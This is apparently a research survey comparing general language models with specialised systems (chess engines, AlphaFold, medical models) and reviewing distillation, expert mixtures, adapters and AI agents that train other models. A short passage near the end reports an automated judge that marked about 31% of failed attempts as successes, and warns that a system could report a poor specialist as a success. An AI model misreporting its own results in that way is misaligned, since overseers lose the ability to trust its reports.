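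Chollet and colleagues warn that general models' results depend on how well their training covers a domain, and that this has led to new forms of benchmark contamination. Several laboratories now publish ARC scores, which gives them a reason to train their models on similar puzzles. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore come from training general models specifically for such puzzles.

### Medicine

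*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported a well-known early win for a general model. Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 elaborate prompts but no extra medical training. For each exam question, they added similar practice questions to the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 had written. They then asked the question several times with the options in different orders and took the most common answer. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%.

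The two systems came from different base models, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless, and GPT-4 might have benefited from it too. The practice questions were also a mild form of specialisation. Within a year, OpenAI's o1-preview did even better without the special prompts, much as o3 later outperformed the contest strategy.

Comparing each medical model with the general model it came from is more informative. *Medmarks* (2026), a large collection of medical tests, did this and found that the medical versions improved on most datasets. On open-ended tasks, for instance, the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 0.57 and the general model Qwen3 scored 0.52. This is probably the best recent evidence on medical tuning, because the models in each pair differ mainly in the extra training. But *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests whether models can judge the quality of research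 papers, found a significant difference in only one pair.

The two results may differ because tuning adds medical facts more readily than it improves reasoning. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. MedGemma, Google's medical version of a fairly small general model, averaged 78.5% on psychiatric tasks, close to the 80.4% of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It was among the best models on factual multiple-choice questions, but it scored 81.7% on treatment plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, while leading general models scored about 96% on both.

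Specialised models have a stronger position in medical imaging. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often did better on the types of image they were trained on. But after modest further training, general models frequently matched or beat the ready-made specialists. Hospitals with enough labelled images may therefore not have to choose between the two designs.

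There is little evidence comparing current frontier models with specialised systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60.9%, but OpenAI ran the test itself and didn't include any medically tuned model.

### Chess

Chess programs still play far better than general language models. The ratings use a formula in which a player with a lead of d points can expect to score

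1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 600 gives 0.97.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several models in 32 games each against chess engines of known strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The chess engine Stockfish was rated 2085 when it could examine only 100 positions per move, and 2838 when it could examine 3,000, which takes an ordinary computer a few milliseconds. One game with Sol often cost more than $15. A rating based on 32 games could easily be wrong by 100 points, but both models were more than 600 points below Stockfish at 3,000 positions. The paper didn't test GPT-6 Astra.

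The general models evidently couldn't call a strong engine, because with one they would have won nearly every game. They have improved quickly without an engine's help. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier group of models, and only o3 beat the average chess.com user, who has a rating of 611. The two studies use different rating scales, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the rate of progress.

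Bhaskar's group also built QUEEN, which joins Leela, a chess network with 240 million weights, to a small general language model. Extra layers let the language model use Leela's internal calculations as it writes. QUEEN reached 2697, close to the median grandmaster on the same scale, and it explains its moves in English. On ordinary positions, its first choice was a serious mistake 2.9% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Gemini. Chess moves can't be taken back, so small differences in error rates have large effects. If mistakes were independent, QUEEN would make 40 moves without one in about 31% of games, and Gemini in about 1%.

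QUEEN is less good at explaining. Sol, as the judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61. Sol may favour its own style, but the paper also reports that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

The best chess engines are much stronger than all of these systems. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, taken from a list based on games between computers.

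### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, partly by looking for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. AlphaFold 2 learned to combine such clues by training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades.

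In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100 in the main blind test of protein structure prediction. A score above 90 means a prediction is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. Other groups have since built similar systems, including Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a drug will bind.

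Researchers have had little reason to test an unaided general language model on protein structure prediction. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 could write rough atomic coordinates for single amino acids and, with help from a mathematics tool, for a simple helix. Predicting how a chain of several hundred amino acids folds is much harder. A general model with access to AlphaFold can provide an excellent structure, but AlphaFold makes the prediction.

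The general learning method behind language models works well for predicting protein structures when applied to protein data, while general models trained mostly on human writing do much worse. Researchers at Meta trained a network to fill in missing amino acids in millions of protein sequences, just as language models fill in missing words. They used it to build ESMFold, which predicts structures much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurately overall.

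### The effect of tools

| Task and date | Specialised system | General model | Main inequality | Could the general model call the specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming olympiad, 2024 problems | o1-ioi: 213 of 600 | o3: 395.64 | o3 was newer and had more training | No, but both could run their own code |
| Mathematical olympiads, 2024 and 2025 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model: 35 each | Different exams; AlphaProof took up to three days | No |
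| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | TRM: 7.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.9%; Grok 4: 16.0% | TRM had practised on ARC; the general models were vastly larger | No |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | TRM's successor: about 8.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 95.0% | Size and training budget | No |
| Medical exam questions, 2023 | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4 with special prompts: 90.2% | Different base models | No |
| Psychiatric tasks, 2025 | MedGemma: 78.5% | DeepSeek-R1: 80.4% | DeepSeek-R1 was much larger | No |
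| Chess, 2026 | Stockfish at 3,000 positions: 2838; QUEEN: 2697 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2201 | Years of chess-specific engineering | Evidently not |
| Protein structure, 2020 onwards | AlphaFold 2: about 92 of 100 | No comparable score | General models learn mostly from text and images | Not applicable |

If Gemini could call the chess engine Stockfish, it would play at Stockfish's strength as long as it copied the moves correctly. The score would then measure a composite system in which a general model coordinates a specialist. That score should matter to a customer who wants good moves, but it wouldn't show whether general training makes chess engines unnecessary, because the engine would be choosing the moves.

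A general model can also write its own tool. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), coding agents wrote complete chess engines in many programming languages. The strongest, written in Java, was rated about 2096, and another Java engine was rated nearly 600 points lower. The study used its own reference opponents, so these ratings aren't directly comparable with Gemini's. The agents acted as generators, although their engines were far weaker than Stockfish. A model that writes its own engine deserves more credit for the result than one that downloads Stockfish, but a score alone doesn't show which it did.

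The software around a model can greatly change its score, even when that software contains no specialist. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The reasoning settings differed slightly too, but the 37-point gap is larger than most of those between specialists and general models in the table.

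### What might explain who wins

How well a model does in a domain seems to depend more on the kind of training than on the amount of text about the domain. General models do well in programming, mathematics and medicine, which all have a great deal of text, but they lose to specialised systems in chess, which has many books and millions of recorded games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama language model that reached an estimated chess rating of 2630 after training on chess data, against about 1750 for the general model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The amount of text also doesn't easily explain results on ARC-AGI-2, where general models now solve nearly all the puzzles although little text explains them.

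Checkable answers help developers train any system by trial and error. Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training covers the necessary knowledge and something can check the results. This is consistent with the success of general models in programming and mathematics, but the specialised systems AlphaProof, Stockfish and TRM also relied on exact answers. Whether answers can be checked seems to determine how well both general and specialised systems can perform, but it is a poor guide to which will perform better.

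The format of the data is a more plausible explanation for the specialists' lead. Specialists do better on protein structures and some medical images, which differ greatly from the text that general models mostly learn from. An early version of QUEEN fell from 1782 to 514 when Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They gave the same figure of 514 to a model that lost every game. This drop is only weak evidence that format matters, because removing Leela also removed its knowledge of chess, and the Llama model played well from text. An unfamiliar format is probably an obstacle mainly because general models have had so little practice with it.

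Cost and speed explain several of the specialists' remaining advantages. Stockfish can examine hundreds of thousands of positions in the time Sol takes to write one sentence of reasoning, and such exact, repetitive calculation works well in chess. NVARC beat many systems that cost more, on a budget of $0.20 per puzzle. But TRM shows that low cost alone doesn't produce the best score, and general models can sometimes make up for a lack of specialised machinery by reasoning for longer.

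The age of the systems explains the results as well as any property of the domain does. OpenAI's o3 beat a specialist made from its predecessor, GPT-4 beat one made from a different and probably weaker model, and the general models of 2025 took the mathematical olympiad a year after AlphaProof did. Chess is the clear exception, since Stockfish has stayed ahead through many generations of language models. Because there are so few cases and several explanations fit each one, nobody can reliably separate their effects.

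### Why no single comparison decides the route to AGI

Many of the specialists in these tests began as general models. OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1, Google made MedGemma from its general Gemma model, and AlphaProof started with a pretrained language model. If MedGemma had beaten every rival, the result would have supported both specialisation and the idea of building one general core and deriving specialists from it. Comparing finished systems measures how well each performs, but the disagreement about AGI is largely about how such systems are developed.

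The tasks in these comparisons are also unrepresentative. A head-to-head test needs a specialist, and people build specialists for tasks that are valuable and stable and have plenty of data. Nobody has built one for most small office jobs, such as working out why two spreadsheets disagree. A general model has no specialist competitor for those jobs, even if it is mediocre at them. A generator would have to produce specialists for such jobs at an acceptable price, and a match between Gemini and Stockfish does not show what that price would be.

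Results also go out of date quickly, and a specialised system has to be compared with a different general model every few months. TRM was ahead of several leading general models in October 2025 and more than 80 points behind a year later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65.

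None of these comparisons was a properly controlled experiment. Among the programming results, the comparison between o1 and o1-ioi comes closest, and the specialised o1-ioi won easily. But o1-ioi had received extra training and thousands of additional attempts, so we can't tell how much o1 would have gained if the same resources had been spent on general improvements.

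## Experiments on combining domains and extracting specialists

Researchers can train copies of one network on different combinations of domains and keep everything else the same, which separates the effect of specialising from the effects of age, size and training. They have also measured how much skill remains when developers combine several specialists into one general model, or train a small specialist from a large general one.

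### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured what a network gains in one domain from earlier training in another. They trained some networks only on code in the programming language Python, and others on English text and then on Python. They then worked out how much extra Python a code-only network would have needed to predict code as well as a pretrained network of the same size. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

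extra data = k × D^α × N^β

Here D is the number of characters of Python that the pretrained network received, and N is the number of weights in the network. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python (several thousand lines), the formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore as useful as about 475 times the Python the network had. (The team's own chart shows a figure closer to 1,000 for this case, so the formula is a rough guide.) With ten times as much Python, the benefit rises to about 215 million characters, but that is only 72 times the data available, so pretraining helps most in a domain with very little data of its own.

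The benefit also grows with the size of the network. Ten times as many weights multiplies it by 2.4, about as much as a hundred times more Python would. Including related code in the pretraining data helped less than the team had guessed. When half of the data was code in other programming languages, the benefit in the example is about 546 million characters, less than four times the figure for English alone.

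Pretraining could also do harm. When Python data was plentiful, networks with a million weights predicted code better if they had never seen English, and further training on Python did not close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", though they acknowledged that better training settings might have fixed it. They also tested only one target domain.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula in which the amount of pretraining varies as well:

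error = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of data from the domain itself. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G untouched, so only data from the domain can reduce that part of the error. If a generator could estimate G cheaply, it would know whether to look for a better core or to collect more X-rays.

### Languages that compete for weights

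Human languages are a convenient test of sharing because researchers can add them one at a time and measure each in the same way. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on networks with up to 8 billion weights.

In one set of experiments, they trained a network on two languages in equal parts and measured how much text it needed to match a network that had read 42 billion tokens of a single language. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual network would need 84 billion tokens, and the pair would score zero. Positive scores mean transfer and negative scores mean interference. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian. But the average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that don't. Whether one language helped another also didn't predict whether the second helped the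 first. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, so the scores for individual pairs are less certain than the averages.

A network needs more capacity to handle more languages equally well. Under the law that Longpre and colleagues fitted, expanding a model from 10 languages to 40 without losing performance takes about 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much total text, or about 3.8 times the computation. Training four separate ten-language models of the original size would take 4 times the computation. The shared model therefore takes about 4% less computation to train, but about 40% more to produce each answer because its network is larger.

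The larger saving is in data. The 40-language model needs 32% less text in each language, which matters a great deal for languages with few books and websites. This agrees with Baxter's theory that learning related tasks together reduces the number of examples each one needs. It also suggests that whether sharing a model is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarce.

The same study compared fine-tuning a multilingual network with training a new one from scratch as ways to get a specialist in a single language. With networks of 2 billion weights, the fine-tuned one was better at first, but the new one overtook it after between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few domains have that much data. A greenhouse with twenty sensors, each recording once a minute, would collect about 105 million readings in ten years, less than a thousandth of the lower figure. Sensor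 readings aren't text, so the comparison is loose, but most of a generator's customers would probably have far too little data for a new network to overtake a fine-tuned one.

### Interference between skills

Skills can also compete later, when developers improve a trained model by reinforcement learning. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on four domains either separately or together. Separate training was clearly better for mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly better for code. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found the same with just mathematics and chat. Models trained on an equal mix of the two, or a nine-to-one mix in either direction, always did worse in each domain than the best specialist.

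Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, got a more mixed result with five domains: mathematics, science, code, following instructions and using software tools. Their jointly trained model with 8 billion weights beat the mathematics specialist by about 7 points on two recent exams from AIME, an American mathematics contest. On a test of following instructions, it scored 4.9 points below that domain's specialist.

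The pattern depended on how the domains were related. Practising mathematics alone raised science scores by about 5 points, nearly as much as practising science did, and code belonged to the same helpful group. Following instructions and using tools had little in common with the rest. When nothing transferred to a domain, the model improved there in proportion to the number of practice problems it received in that domain. Instruction-following problems made up only 19% of the mixture, so much of the shortfall may have come from lack of practice. Lack of practice is a weaker objection to general models than interference, because a developer can fix it by training for longer. But there was some interference too, since training a model to follow instructions made it worse at using tools.

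Mathematics and chat may be an especially hard pair to combine, which would explain why changing their proportions did not help. The conclusion that general training harms specialised skill is too broad, because training on other domains as well improved mathematical performance in one experiment and reduced it in another.

### Do the experts in a mixture correspond to subjects?

Developers can reduce the competition by giving a network many more weights and using only a few of them at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, which engineers call experts, and a router that scores them for every token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

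output = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x) + ...

where each g is the importance that the router gives to a chosen expert E.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a very large example in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for each token. In each layer, the router picks six of 384 experts, and one more always runs. The six can be chosen in about 4.3 trillion ways.

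Developers don't assign the experts in a mixture-of-experts model to subjects such as medicine, law or programming, although the name may suggest it. The router learns along with the rest of the network and chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so one sentence about a court case passes through hundreds of experts. Developers also usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, which discourages it from sending all legal text to the same experts.

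Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked at which experts three such models used for exam questions in many subjects. The models relied mostly on the same small group, which the researchers call a "standing committee", whatever the subject. This group seemed to handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside it supplied more of the subject knowledge. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a test of individual experts, in which researchers took the 20 internal features that best predicted when a router would choose an expert and grouped them by meaning. A true subject specialist would have all 20 in one group, but the features were spread over many unrelated groups.

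Other work has found more specialisation. A survey, *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), reports that experts tend to specialise in languages, patterns of syntax or particular sets of tokens, and that the developers of one open model, OLMoE, found strong specialisation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines single units inside the experts that matter for only one domain. If law accounts for 10% of all such units in a layer but 25% of those in a certain expert, that expert is 2.5 times richer in law than average. The study found enriched experts for every domain tested. Overuse of a few popular experts can't explain this, because no expert can be above average in every domain at once.

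These findings are compatible, because law can make up 2.5 times the average share of an expert's input and still be less than half of it. For models that also take images, *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that how strongly the router favours its top choice depends more on whether the input is text or part of an image than on whether the subject is medicine or mathematics.

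Goldfeder and colleagues are right that these models save computation by dividing the work. But the divisions don't match the fields in which anyone would buy a specialist. A hospital couldn't extract the medically enriched experts and use them alone, because they would lack the committee of experts that handles grammar and reasoning.

### From specialists back to a general model

If joint training dilutes or damages some skills, developers can train specialists separately and combine them afterwards. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SEAgent* with a model that operates desktop software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, using five programs that included the image editor GIMP and a word processor. One model generated practice tasks, the agent attempted them, and another model used screenshots to judge which steps were right. The agent learned from these judgements, and the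 tasks grew harder as it improved.

The researchers distilled five specialists into one model by fine-tuning it on 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts, then trained it further on all five programs.

| Agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3% |
| One model trained directly on all five programs | 30.6% |
| Five specialists, each tested on its own program | 32.2% |
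| One model distilled from the specialists and trained further | 34.5% |
| People | 74.5% |

The final model did better than the specialists on every program, which is encouraging for combining breadth with skill. But its lead amounts to only about three of the test's roughly 136 tasks. It also benefited from all the specialists' practice plus another round of its own. With the same total amount of training, the model that learned the five programs directly might have caught up, and it was already slightly ahead of the specialist on GIMP.

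DeepSeek has used a similar method at a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company made copies of one pretrained model and trained each with reinforcement learning in a single domain. The domains were writing, general questions and six specialised areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. DeepSeek reports that a model trained on these examples was marginally worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains removed the difference.

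In 2026 the company dropped the mixed stage. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a replacement called on-policy distillation, in which more than ten specialists teach one student. The student writes its own answer to, say, a mathematics problem. At each token, the mathematics specialist gives the probability it would have assigned to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. The size of the mismatch is

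Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the specialist's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If only two tokens are possible and the student gives them 60% and 40% while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, the mismatch is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It falls to zero when the two agree.

The student learns from its own answers because, as the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, a student that only learns from its teachers' answers gets no guidance about the situations its own mistakes lead to.

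Several other developers now use the method. Solar Open 2 combines twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made from five, and attributes a "see-saw effect", where improving one domain makes another worse, to older ways of combining specialists. Each practice problem goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the teaching work per problem.

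Developers' reports on their own products are weak evidence that the method is better than the alternatives. Wu and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they gave every method the same specialists and data. One alternative was to merge the specialists by adding 60% of each one's weight changes to the original model, which takes only minutes. The table gives their results for two Qwen models. (The one with 8 billion weights is an older release, which is why it starts lower.)

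| Method | Training cost, with five specialists as 1 | Average score, 4 billion weights | Average score, 8 billion weights | AIME 2026, 8 billion | Instruction test, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 57.0 | 42.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 |
| Five specialists, each in its own domain | 1 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 39.9 | 42.8 |
| One model trained on everything | About 0.6 | 62.3 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
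| Merged weights | Just over 1 | 63.7 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| On-policy distillation | Under 1.2 | 63.3 | 53.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 |

The three combined models' averages are within 1.4 points of each other, so the choice of method matters much less than the developers' reports suggest. Distillation preserved each specialist's skill most evenly, but the student didn't outperform its teachers on average, and nothing in the training rewards it for doing so. Wu and colleagues also found that on AIME, the combined models had no measurable advantage over the original when each model could make 32 attempts at a problem. The extra training mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

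Specialists become harder to combine as they move further from the model they all started from. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined six specialists that had been trained more heavily. Merging the weights recovered at most 42% of the specialists' average gain, and plain on-policy distillation recovered only 30%. The team recovered 97%, compared with 79.8% for an earlier method, by starting the student from the average of all the models, training it on questions that a specialist could answer but it couldn't, and giving every specialist equal weight in the training.

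Those percentages exaggerate the practical difference. The specialists scored only 3.6 points higher than the student on average, so the improvement from 79.8% to 97% added about 0.6 points, mostly on tests that the company, Kuaishou, hasn't published. In an open test with a smaller model, the two methods reached 97.5% and 94.1%.

All these specialists came from one parent model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists in areas such as reading documents and controlling robots, and points out that a shared parent gives them the same design and vocabulary. Developers need the same design to merge weights, and the same vocabulary to compare probabilities token by token. A hospital that bought its fracture detector and its heart-measuring program from different firms couldn't combine them in these ways.

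The general and specialised routes are therefore less distinct in practice than in the debate about AGI. DeepSeek's general model contains skills that separate specialists learned, and those specialists all started as copies of a general model. This is closer to Drexler's picture of specialised work inside a larger system than to the idea of one network learning everything at once. But the customer still receives one general model, and Wu and colleagues found that plain joint training does nearly as well for about half the total cost.

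### Small students of large models

A generator needs to do the reverse and extract a small, low-compute specialist from a large core. DeepSeek tested two ways of doing this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced R1, a reasoning model built on a model with 671 billion weights. Both started from the same Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The first trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The second only fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions.

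| Test | Small model trained directly | Small model distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning on the small model and needed much less computation, not counting the computation used to train R1, the teacher. Good solutions are probably too rare for a small model to find many by trial and error, whereas a large model can find them and the small model can learn from them. DeepSeek's engineers added that surpassing the best existing models would still require a strong base model and large-scale reinforcement learning.

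*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by researchers mostly at Apple, accounts for the computation used to train the teacher. The researchers trained students and teachers of many sizes on general text and fitted a formula for how well each student would predict it. If a good teacher already exists, or if one teacher will serve many students, distillation gives better results than ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which is larger for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up, as training from scratch did in the language experiments. If a developer wants only one student and has no teacher, ordinary training is usually the better choice. The teacher is in effect a shared core, which takes the same computation to train however many students learn from it.

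The experiments also showed that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. If the gap in ability is too large, a small network can't imitate its teacher well and may learn more from a weaker one. A generator that always used its most capable model as the teacher would therefore do badly.

These results favour the generator's side of the argument, because its core already exists and it would make many specialists. But the students in the Apple study were small general models, so the formula does not directly predict how much medicine a small network can learn from a large one. The R1 comparison covers domains with checkable answers, where developers can discard the teacher's mistakes before training the student, which is harder to do with advice on treating chronic pain.

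### Adapters written from a description

Distillation still requires a training run for every specialist. Some researchers have tried to avoid this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights for another network.

Hypernetworks would struggle to write billions of weights, but an adapter can be very small. The usual type, called LoRA, leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

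new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training only these weights is often enough. Wu and colleagues' specialists, when trained as adapters, scored within 1.4 points of fully fine-tuned ones on every test.

Text-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in 2025, generates such adapters from a sentence or two describing the task. A language model first turns the description, such as "solve arithmetic word problems step by step", into a list of numbers. From this list, the hypernetwork produces A and B for each layer of a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on 479 language tasks with labelled examples. They generated an adapter from each task's description, measured the errors the model made with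 it, and adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce them. After training, the hypernetwork could produce an adapter for a new task in a single quick calculation, without any examples.

In the notation used earlier, this is a literal G(description), and in form it is the closest of these methods to a generator. On tests that the method hadn't trained on, the generated adapters clearly improved the base model. But they were only slightly better than a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, and generally worse than an adapter trained on examples from the test's own domain. Performance dropped when the descriptions didn't match the task, so the wording carried useful information.

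The new tasks were also fairly familiar. They included school mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and short programs, all of which the base model could already attempt. A description can tell such a model which of its abilities to use and how to format its answer, but it can't supply facts that neither the model nor the hypernetwork has learned. For example, a paragraph about a greenhouse would not contain the relation between night temperature and the April harvest.

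Later systems give the hypernetwork more information. Drag-and-Drop LLMs (2025) generates an adapter from a batch of sample questions without answers. It reports average gains of up to 30% on unfamiliar datasets, but over adapters trained for other datasets, which are easy to beat. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) turns a document into an adapter, so a model can answer questions about the text without having it in the prompt. This addresses the problem of missing facts, but only when a document containing them already exists.

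### The work that people still did

Together, these methods handle the middle of a generator's job fairly well. Developers can start from a shared core, produce a specialist with much less data, shrink it so it takes little compute to run, and return its skills to the core for later use. Adapters make each specialist small enough that developers can store thousands of them.

People still did most of the work at the start and end of these experiments. They decided that mathematics and programming were separate domains and set the number of specialists at six or twelve. Wu and colleagues prepared between about 10,000 and 50,000 practice problems for each domain and supplied a program to check the answers. None of these studies started from a customer's vague request or tracked a specialist in use to see whether it needed revising.

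Automation has gone furthest in supplying practice tasks. DeepSeek reports that its software generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training V3.2 to act as an agent, though engineers had to build that software first. Sun and colleagues' system went further by exploring each desktop program, writing its own guidebook and setting itself harder tasks without human examples.

Judging the results was much less reliable. In tests on professional and office software, about 31% of the attempts that Sun and colleagues' judge marked as successful had failed. The agent improved anyway, probably because the correct judgements outnumbered the wrong ones. The researchers could confirm the improvement only because the final test used human-written rules. In a new domain without such a test, a generator using this judge could produce a poor specialist and report it as a success.

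## Trials in which AI systems build other AI systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write files, run programs, search the web and react to the results. Since 2025, researchers have given such agents a computer and a goal and let them train other models for hours or days. The agents do parts of an engineer's job that people did themselves in the experiments on distillation and adapters. The trials differ a lot in how much of the job they leave to the agents, so both what each system received at the start and what it delivered matter.

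### Automated machine learning

The idea is older than language models. During the 2010s, engineers built automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which takes a table of labelled data, tries many standard learning methods and settings, and keeps the combination that does best on held-out rows. The user still had to supply the table and choose the column to predict. Other programs searched for network designs. One, run by Google researchers in 2016, trained 12,800 small image networks and found a design about as accurate as the best of those designed by people.

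Those searches combined parts that people had already invented. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an attempt to search without such parts. Each candidate was a short program made of basic mathematical operations, with separate functions for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from each example. The search began with empty programs, changed them at random and periodically kept those that did best on small tasks. It eventually produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. On a simplified photograph task, its best program was slightly more accurate than a simple two-layer network designed by hand.

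The researchers also started the search from an existing algorithm and varied the task. When the examples were easy to memorise, the programs acquired something like dropout, a standard technique that adds noise to disrupt memorising. When the programs had to learn quickly, they acquired a schedule that shrinks the learning steps over time. The search was a small-scale generator because it fitted the learning method to the domain, but the tasks were tiny and most of what it found was already in textbooks.

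### A learning rule discovered by machine

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, pursued the same aim for programs that learn from rewards. People designed the rule that DeepMind's Atari player, DQN, used to correct its estimates. Oh and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had a second network supply the rule. This network read a learner's recent experience and output targets, and the learner moved its predictions towards them. Some of those predictions had no preassigned meaning, so the rule could use them for whatever helped.

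Training ran in two nested loops:

- Inner loop: the learner changes its weights as the rule directs.
- Outer loop: the rule changes so that learners trained with it earn more reward.

The team ran many learners at once on 57 Atari games, for roughly 600 million steps per game. According to davidlxu's notes on the paper (2026), the resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on those games, higher than the rules people had designed. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester's play is 1.

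Oh and colleagues then froze the rule and used it to train new learners in environments that had not been used to develop it. It worked well in ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and in the survival game Crafter. In the dungeon game NetHack, it would have placed third in a 2021 contest, without the game-specific help that the leading entries used. A second rule, Disco103, was developed on a more varied set of environments and performed better still. Baxter's theory gives reason to hope for such results.

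The machine designed the general learning algorithm (A in the earlier notation). Somebody still had to provide each game and its rewards, and each game still needed its own training run. The unfamiliar environments were also all games with scores. Moving from *Pong* to NetHack is a much bigger change than moving from tomatoes to peppers, but much smaller than moving from games to X-rays.

### AlphaEvolve

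Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves ordinary programs. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program (which may be quite naive), and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go back into the pool. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. AutoML-Zero used a similar loop but made random changes, whereas AlphaEvolve's changes come from a model trained on a large amount of existing code.

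In one of its best-known results, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications, a method that also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve had improved data-centre scheduling enough to recover 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and had sped up part of the code that trains Gemini, cutting total training time by 1%. Google's engineers had already tuned the code that AlphaEvolve improved, which may be why the gains were small.

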